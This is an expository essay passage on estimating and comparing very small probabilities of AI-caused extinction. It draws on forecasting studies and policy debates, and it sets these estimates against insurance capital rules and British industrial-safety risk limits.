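There is good evidence that fine distinctions between less extreme probabilities carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts about world politics by 1,832 people, on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal ranges, rounded each forecast to the middle of its range and recalculated the Brier scores. Rounding made the scores worse, which would not have happened if the finer distinctions had been noise.

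| Number of ranges | Median rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Median rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their scores were already very low. If the event doesn't happen, rounding a 1% forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven ranges, makes its Brier score about 50 times as high but adds only 0.005.

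Rounding forecasts below about 14% to 7% made superforecasters' predictions considerably less accurate, but for forecasters as a whole it slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median log score by 7.5%. Many people who gave very low probabilities had apparently been too confident.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many ranges each person could divide the probability scale into before further precision stopped helping. Their deliberately cautious estimate for superforecasters averaged 11.3. Eleven equal ranges are each about nine percentage points wide, so the lowest would contain 8%, 0.1% and 1 in a million. A wrong answer of 0% or 100% has an infinite penalty under log scoring, so for those scores the researchers had to change every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, which affected 19% of the data.

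People in the study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The results are strong evidence against replacing percentages with words like "unlikely" when forecasting the next few months of world politics, but they can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 0.001% chance.

### The existential risk tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included some questions with early deadlines, partly to see whether accurate forecasters viewed extinction differently from the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled.

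Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change works well on such questions until one of the events happens.

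AI progress was faster than most participants expected. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

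If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, or six bits. They are far from independent, since one general advance in AI can raise all four scores, so the real weight of evidence is smaller. The results also concern how quickly AI improves, and someone can predict that correctly but still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Worried and unworried participants did about equally well, so their scores give little reason to trust either group's estimates more.

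Waiting until 2100 to see which forecast was better won't help much either. Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity goes extinct, and its survival would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction from AI over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1, or 0.04 bits.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Some tiny probabilities are trustworthy because people understand exactly what produces them. A lottery operator knows the chance of winning without having to watch millions of draws. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the harder case of a scientific argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The argument gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

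$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The second term of the formula is then 1 in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure.

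With those two assumptions fixed, making the calculated risk smaller soon stops mattering:

| Risk according to the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million |
| impossible | 1 in a million |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of particle colliders, once spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. A probability of $10^{-40}$ is 93 bits below 1 in a trillion, but using it instead would not visibly change the right-hand column.

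The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

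The example closest to extinction is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk.

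Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because only people on surviving planets can observe it. They corrected for this and found that the risk was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year. The original conclusion was right, but nobody could have known that until Tegmark and Bostrom checked the argument.

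Allowing for a possible flaw in a calculated risk of 1 in a billion nearly always raises the estimate. The flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but the estimate can fall by at most 1 in a billion. Near 100%, allowing for error nearly always lowers the estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of doom is wrong, and that doom would then be 50% likely. The estimate falls to 99.5%, which raises the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

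Independent arguments lower the floor, which answers another objection, that nobody could ever show anything is safe because every argument might be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still 1 in 1,000, the floor drops to 1 in a billion.

Applying the formula to AI needs care, because a personal estimate should already include the chance of being wrong. Claire, the sceptic in the adversarial collaboration who gave 1 in a billion, may have allowed for this, but her estimate would then require extraordinary confidence. A 1% chance of a flaw in her reasoning and a 1% risk of catastrophe if there is one already give a risk of 1 in 10,000. To keep the risk near 1 in a billion, the two figures, if equal, would each have to be about 1 in 32,000.

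### Why zero is a special case

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* takes this further. In log-odds, 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every other probability, so no finite amount of evidence can move someone from a probability between them to either one. Someone who starts at 0 can't leave it, because zero odds times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

Yudkowsky compared 0 and 1 to infinity, which mathematicians don't count as a real number. He acknowledged that it would be awkward to stop treating them as probabilities, since many theorems rely on the probabilities of all possible outcomes adding up to 1. Most people can keep those theorems and still follow the practical advice not to answer 0% when they mean "very unlikely". Taken literally, the six superforecasters' answers of 0% for extinction from AI mean that no evidence could ever raise their estimates.

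### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to one-off events. Their concern is that a government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify doing so, and a number is no justification unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. They consider three possible sources:

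- **Past cases.** Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for superintelligent AI. The extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution are too different to help.
- **A reliable theory.** Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.
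- **Personal judgment.** People might trust a forecaster with a good record, but a record on elections says little about extinction, and scores hardly punish people who overestimate rare risks.

They illustrate the scoring problem with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the two forecasters answer different questions, it takes about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one will have the better log score. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

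These numbers are much larger than 450 because luck on the ordinary questions makes the difference on the rare ones harder to detect. If both forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events below 1%, and about 1,200 of those would be enough to reach 20 to 1. With evenly spread probabilities, that means about 120,000 questions in total. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate their case when they call such overestimation undetectable, though they are right in practice, because Friedman and colleagues had only 380 questions.

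They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Log scoring could also push estimates up, because a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. An uncertain forecaster therefore has a reason to answer near the top of their range.

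Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The probability that follows from this uncertainty is the arithmetic mean, 0.34%, which is also the answer with the best expected log score. Reporting it is not an exaggeration, although Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value, 0.01%, may be closer to what we mean by the forecaster's "true belief".

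In the most direct reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting platform Metaculus points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, so one can ask by how much. Avoiding numbers would only make such claims harder to compare.

Hickman also argues that changes in an estimate are useful information. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers disagreed about whether it would. Metaculus's combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This shows that forecasts can track a one-off event, but the invasion was only weeks away and its probability was near the middle of the scale.

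Another of Hickman's examples shows how easy it is to make mistakes with very small probabilities. A person puts AI risk at 1 in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happened. That is a thousandfold update, though Hickman calls it tenfold. Under the limit described earlier, an event that would raise an estimate a thousandfold can have at most a 0.1% chance, so someone who gives the attack a 1% chance and would update this way can't consistently start at 1 in a million.

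A few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* answered the complaint that nobody knows enough about AI to give a number. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased if you don't know which way. The probability is the same although you know much less about the second coin. A probability therefore isn't meant to show how much its author knows, and anyone who wants to know that has to ask separately.

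Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with that essay, since they object only to using the numbers in policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses policy more directly, arguing that because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgment, as the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger did.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restricting AI, it is also too uncertain to justify confidence that restrictions would do harm. On this view, governments should look for policies that help if the risk is negligible, as the essay recommends, but also check that they help if the risk is high.

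Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a political principle, and better forecasting can't settle whether it should apply when the possible harm is extinction. Their criticism of the numbers is convincing for fine distinctions, such as between 0.01% and 0.1%, but less convincing as a reason to ignore the difference between 1 in a million and 10%, because a government that ignores the estimates still has to act as if the risk were large or small.

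### Belief and plausibility

Some of the dispute comes from using one number to express both how likely a catastrophe is and how much anyone knows about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes separating the two.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you go only by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

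An expert's view of AI risk can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$, Plausibility is $C + I$, and Lohn calculates the probability as $C/(C+N)$. Very different states of knowledge can then produce the same probability, such as the 25% with which the concerned group began the adversarial collaboration:

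| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The concerned group and the sceptics could even have had the same Belief. If both had a $C$ of 0.0005, the sceptics could reach their 0.1% with an $N$ of 0.4995, and the concerned group could reach 25% with an $N$ of 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this was the case, since the two groups' arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for it.

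The formula for probability leaves out ignorance, and this choice greatly affects the result. If the expert in the second row split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability would be 49.9%.

The results also depend on how analysts combine experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If each is undecided about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives 4.2%. Multiplying their odds gives the same result, and treats both experts as having started from 50% and found evidence against catastrophe. Yager's rule, another method, counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

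Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce strange results and that experts would still be estimating something nobody can measure. They may even be less accurate with these methods than with probabilities, which they have practised more. Splitting an estimate into three parts also doesn't make its smallest part easier to check, so telling a Belief of 0.1% from one of 0.01% is as hard as telling apart probabilities of the same sizes.

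The brief's practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. It recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe, and also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert who says 0.1% because of strong evidence of safety would answer the last two questions differently from one who says 0.1% because nothing alarming has come to mind.

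## How insurers and safety regulators handle rare disasters

Insurers and safety regulators have to act on small probabilities that nobody can check. An insurer uses them to decide how much money to keep in reserve, and a regulator uses them to decide whether a chemical plant may open. Both usually begin by stating each probability for a set period, most often one year.

### Return periods

A "100-year flood" is a flood so large that each year has a 1%, or 1-in-100, chance of one at least that size. Its return period, 100 years, is 1 divided by the annual probability. The year after a town has such a flood, its chance of another is still 1%, though some people take the name to mean that the town is safe for another 99 years.

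If the annual probability is $p$ and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance of getting through all $n$ years without one. For a 1% flood over 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, $0.99^{30}$ is 0.74, so the chance of a flood is 26%. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is slightly too high because some houses flood twice. Over 100 years, the chance of a 100-year flood is 63%.

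Going from 1% to 26% adds 5.1 bits to the log-odds, although nobody has learned anything new about the river.

Insurers also need to know how large the losses could be, so they plot each size of loss against the annual probability of losing at least that much. Here are some points on such a curve for an imaginary insurer, which in most years loses nothing:

| Loss in a year | Chance of exactly this loss | Chance of at least this loss | Return period | Share of expected loss |
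|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 4% | 5% | 20 years | £4 million |
| £500 million | 0.6% | 1% | 100 years | £3 million |
| £2 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% | 250 years | £8 million |

The expected loss is £15 million a year, and more than half of it comes from the rarest event.

### Showing people a longer period

In 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers neglect their seat belts because they think about one trip at a time. The chance of dying on a single trip may be too low to worry anyone, but a lifetime of driving is more dangerous. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an article from 1985, gives the figures as about 1 in 4 million per trip and 1 in 140 per lifetime, with some 50,000 trips in a lifetime. (These don't quite fit together, since 50,000 trips at 1 in 4 million would make the lifetime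 risk about 1 in 80.)

When Slovic's group gave students the single-trip figures, fewer than 10% said the information would change their use of seat belts. Of those who saw lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more. These were stated intentions, and the students may have acted differently.

Flood insurance experiments have since tested the idea with real money. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes six experiments by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, each with between 1,200 and 2,900 participants. People could pay a small fee or risk a much larger, unlikely loss. Showing them the probability of that loss over a longer period made them more willing to pay. The effect didn't shrink when they made the choice repeatedly and saw the result each time, even though people often stop paying attention to a stated probability once they have experience to rely on.

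A longer period doesn't make insurance a better deal, because the premiums add up too. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do £100,000 of damage, the expected loss is £1,000 a year, or £30,000 over 30 years. A homeowner should compare the first figure with one year's premium or the second with 30 years' premiums. Whoever chooses the period can also make the risk look large or small. For example, the chance of this flood happening today is about 1 in 36,000.

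### Capital for a 1-in-200-year loss

Since 2016, the European Union's Solvency II rules have required insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of possible years. The imaginary insurer above has a 1% chance of losing at least £500 million and a 0.4% chance of losing more than that, so it must hold £500 million in capital. A £2 billion loss would bankrupt it. The requirement would still be £500 million if the worst loss were £20 billion, because the rule limits how often an insurer may fail but not how much it loses when it does.

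No insurer has 200 years of comparable records, so the figure has to come from models, and a run of good years does little to test them. If the true chance that losses exceed the insurer's capital in a given year is 1 in 200, the insurer has an 86% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. If the true chance is 1 in 100, it still has a 74% chance. Thirty good years therefore provide only about 0.2 bits of evidence for 1 in 200 over 1 in 100.

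### Pricing catastrophe bonds

An insurer can pass some of its worst losses to investors by selling a catastrophe bond, which usually lasts a few years. The investors' money goes into a separate account, where it earns interest, and the insurer pays them a yearly premium called the spread. If a specified disaster happens before the bond ends, the insurer takes some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

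Investors bought a record $25.6 billion of these bonds in 2025, bringing the total outstanding to $61.3 billion, according to Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). They bought another $11.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a quarterly record, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

To compare catastrophe bonds, investors divide the spread by the expected loss, the share of their money they would lose in an average year. At the end of 2025, the expected loss was 2.56% and the spread was 5.45%, or 2.13 times as high, according to figures from the consultancy Lane Financial reported by Artemis. Anyone who mistook the spread for the market's estimate of the risk would overstate the risk by a factor of more than two.

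This multiple usually rises as the disaster gets rarer, because investors want to be paid for the uncertainty as well as for the average loss, and the uncertainty shrinks more slowly. Suppose a disaster with annual probability $p$ would wipe out the whole bond. The expected loss is $p$, but the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing a small probability by 100 divides the standard deviation by only about 10. In the table below, I assume that investors charge the expected loss plus 0.183 standard deviations, a figure I chose to match the price at the end of 2025.

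| Annual chance of losing everything | Spread | Multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 1.55 |
| 2.56% | 5.45% | 2.13 |
| 1% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.68% | 6.8 |

Real prices don't follow this formula exactly. The rarest disasters are also the hardest to model, which gives investors another reason to ask for a higher return. Investors also want some minimum return for tying up their money, however remote the loss.

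The price also depends on the market. Artemis says that for bonds of the same expected loss, multiples at the end of 2025 were at or below the lowest of the previous 25 years, so investors were accepting less money to bear the same risk. Across the broader market, Artemis found that the spread above expected loss rose from 2.56% to 2.84% between the end of November and 26 December.

### Limits on the risk of death

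Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, uses limits on a person's annual risk of death. It set them out in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001:

- Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, the risk is normally unacceptable.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

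The two thresholds for the public are 0.01% and 0.0001%. They are 6.6 bits apart in log-odds and lead to very different duties, though many readers would round both percentages to zero. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

ALARP means that a company must keep making a plant safer until the cost of the next improvement would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. A plant that exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 50,000 is well below the upper limit, but the company must still fit a cheap valve if it would halve the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions complaints that the principle is vague, encourages harmful caution and holds back innovation.

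The consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers can also misuse the limits. One mistake is to check each hazard against the limit separately. Ten hazards that each pose a risk just below 1 in 10,000 together pose a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. American rocket regulators used to set three separate limits, of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues note that the regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which kept the total about the same.

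### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk can miss a disaster that would kill many people at once. HSE therefore also treats an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its annual probability is above 1 in 5,000.

Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant, and an accident would kill 50 of them at random. If the accident has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, each resident's annual risk of dying in it is 200 times smaller, or 1 in a million. Each resident's risk is then at HSE's threshold for broadly acceptable risk, while the probability of the accident is at the limit of what HSE will tolerate.

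Regulators often draw such limits on a chart called an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, $N$, and the vertical axis is the annual frequency, $F$, of accidents that kill at least that many people. The diagram is the safety equivalent of the insurer's loss curve. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so that a yearly accident with one death and a once-in-a-million-years accident with thousands of deaths fit on the same chart.

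On these axes a limit is often a straight line, and its slope determines how much stricter the limit becomes for larger accidents. The table extends HSE's figure in two ways:

| Deaths | Annual limit, slope of −1 | Annual limit, slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

With a slope of −1, the frequency must be ten times lower for ten times as many deaths, so frequency times deaths is always 0.01 a year. With a slope of −2, the frequency must be a hundred times lower, which treats one accident with 500 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 50 deaths each.

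Governments differ widely on how much risk of a disaster to accept. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. That is a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 bits, compared with 7.7 bits between the sceptics and the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration. Part of the difference may come from what each limit covers, but the range still shows that agreeing on a probability wouldn't settle whether to accept it.

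### Asteroid scales

Astronomers use the Torino scale to describe impact risks to the public. It combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do into a single value (HandWiki, *Torino Scale*, 2022), a whole number from 0 to 10. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached 3 in early 2025.

Specialists use the Palermo scale, which Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans proposed in 2002 with Steven Chesley and Paul Chodas. It compares an impact with the ordinary risk from asteroids nobody has found yet. New Space Economy gives the formula as

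$$P = \log_{10}\frac{p_i}{f_B\,T} \qquad f_B = 0.03\,E^{-4/5}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the impact, $T$ is the number of years until it would happen and $E$ is its energy in megatons of TNT. The background frequency $f_B$ is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A score of 0 means that the asteroid is as threatening as the background. Each unit is a factor of ten, so +2 means 100 times as threatening and −2 means 1% as threatening. Scores between −2 and 0 warrant careful monitoring, and positive scores generally warrant some concern.

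The impact probability for 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1%, the highest NASA had recorded for an object that large, when the possible impact was 7.8 years away. I assume an energy of 8 megatons, which gives a background frequency of 0.0057 a year, or about 4.4% over 7.8 years. The score is the logarithm of 3.1/4.4, or about −0.16, which means the risk was slightly below the background.

A much less likely impact can score higher if it would do more damage. An asteroid roughly the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, with an energy of 100 million megatons and a 1 in a million chance of hitting Earth in ten years, would score +0.9.

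One could make the same comparison for AI, using natural extinction risks as the background. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Against that, the concerned group's 20% by 2100 would score +3.4 and the sceptics' 0.12% would score +1.2, so even the sceptics' estimate is 16 times the natural risk. The scores depend on the choice of background, and would be lower against the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

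### AI estimates as yearly risks

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, though inside an AI lab the figure may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The comparison is broadly fair, but the risks are measured over different periods. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to 1 in a billion per flight-hour, while estimates of AI risk often cover most of a century.

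If $P$ is the probability over $n$ years and the yearly risk is constant, the yearly risk is

$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

Over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, the formula converts the concerned group's 20% to 0.30% a year, or about 1 in 330. The table ranks this and other estimates alongside the limits used by insurers and HSE, on the assumption that people who answered in 2022 or 2023 would say the same today.

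| | Per year | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' capital rule | 1 in 200 | 31% |
| Concerned group, existential catastrophe | 1 in 330 | 20% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, extinction | 1 in 2,400 | 3% |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.74% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, extinction | 1 in 19,000 | 0.38% |
| Sceptics, existential catastrophe | 1 in 62,000 | 0.12% |
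| HSE's broadly acceptable line | 1 in a million | 0.0074% |

The concerned group's estimate is lower than the probability of the loss for which European insurers must hold capital, so an insurer could meet its legal duty without preparing for an event of that probability. But the estimate is also 30 times HSE's limit for the public. The sceptics' estimate falls between HSE's two lines, where a British company would have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures was grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. Although the sceptics are often described as unworried about AI, their estimate is about 16 times the highest risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

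A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption. The medians from the 2022 tournament imply that the risk changes a great deal over time:

| Period | Superforecasters, extinction per year | AI experts, extinction per year |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2031–2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2051–2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

On these figures, the AI experts' risk estimate is below HSE's upper limit until 2030 and several times higher than the limit afterwards. The risk could be even more concentrated. If all 20% fell in the year when companies first build AI systems far more capable than people, that year's risk would be 1 in 5, and averaging it over 74 years would hide this from whoever had to approve the systems.

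The risk might also fall with experience. A flood plain is about as dangerous after a dry decade as before it, but people who lived safely alongside very capable AI for a decade would have some reason to think it less dangerous.

### Where the comparisons fail

HSE's limits on individual risk concern one person's death. If AI kills everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying that way equals the yearly probability of extinction. The two numbers can therefore go in one table, but the table doesn't show that everyone would die together. HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill 50 people. Lowering it in proportion to the number of deaths (a slope of −1) gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. The sceptics' estimate is about 13 million times higher. HSE never meant its limit to be extended that far, and no safety case could come close to showing that a risk was that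 small.

Insurance can't work for extinction, because it moves money from people who avoided a disaster to people who suffered it, and after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A catastrophe bond that paid out on human extinction would be worthless as protection, so its price couldn't be used to estimate the risk.

HSE's limits also apply to one site with one operator, while the AI estimates cover the whole industry. If five companies each kept their own risk to 1 in a million a year, the industry's total risk would be 1 in 200,000 a year. Regulators compare the limits with estimates built from failure rates of valves, pumps and similar parts, while the AI figures come from people's judgment.

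### Proposed limits for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from an acceptable nuclear meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million a year and concludes that the limit for extinction risk must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. By that standard, he writes, current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

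That factor is right for a 10% risk spread over a century, which is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Dividing the 10% by the proposed limit without first converting it to a yearly risk would give 10 million to 100 million. Russell's limit is less extreme than it may look, because it makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. With 8 billion people alive, it still allows 8 to 80 expected deaths a year.

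At an AI summit in 2026, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, NDTV reported. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies had promised to say at what point severe risks from their systems would be intolerable, but the agreement let them define that point by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI companies mostly use these "capability thresholds", such as the ability to automate cyberattacks, which show that harm is possible but not how probable it is.

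OpenAI's safety framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework 10% on the criterion of stating risk tolerance in numbers, because it doesn't attach a probability to that harm. Across all criteria, the 12 companies' frameworks assessed in the paper scored between 8% and 35%.

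Companies also tend to measure a new model's risk against a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each model is 10% riskier than the last and every company finds that increase acceptable, the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten models.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance how much risk is too much, and use that limit to choose their capability thresholds. A company might, for instance, limit how much a model may raise the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Setting the limit first makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also lets companies treat different dangers consistently, since a limit on expected deaths can cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

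The authors want numerical limits on AI risk to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. These estimates are unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from. A company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it could probably find one. AI also has so many uses that regulators would have to decide which harms count, and people disagree about how to weigh scientific progress against deaths.

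Other proposals use several levels of risk instead of a single limit. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) suggest sorting AI systems by expected harm and deciding in advance which precautions each level requires. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes grading harm in steps such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, a logarithmic scale like the horizontal axis of an F/N diagram. Its example range stops at 10 million deaths, and extinction would kill about 800 times as many people. Caputo and colleagues think the severity of losing control of AI is too hard to estimate for now, so they suggest describing scenarios instead.

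The most detailed attempt is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026). For each way of misusing AI, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $225 million, so AI is responsible for $125 million.

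The method also adjusts for how a company releases the model, because anyone can copy a downloadable model and remove its safeguards. Its inputs are still very rough. The baseline estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage is $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other numbers are only illustrative.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any limit for biological weapons. AI that automates AI research could lead to a loss of control. For that risk, they abandoned expected harm as the measure and proposed a threshold based on how much a model speeds up AI progress. A regulator could measure that speed-up without settling whether the chance of extinction is 0.12% or 20%.

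## What response a small probability justifies

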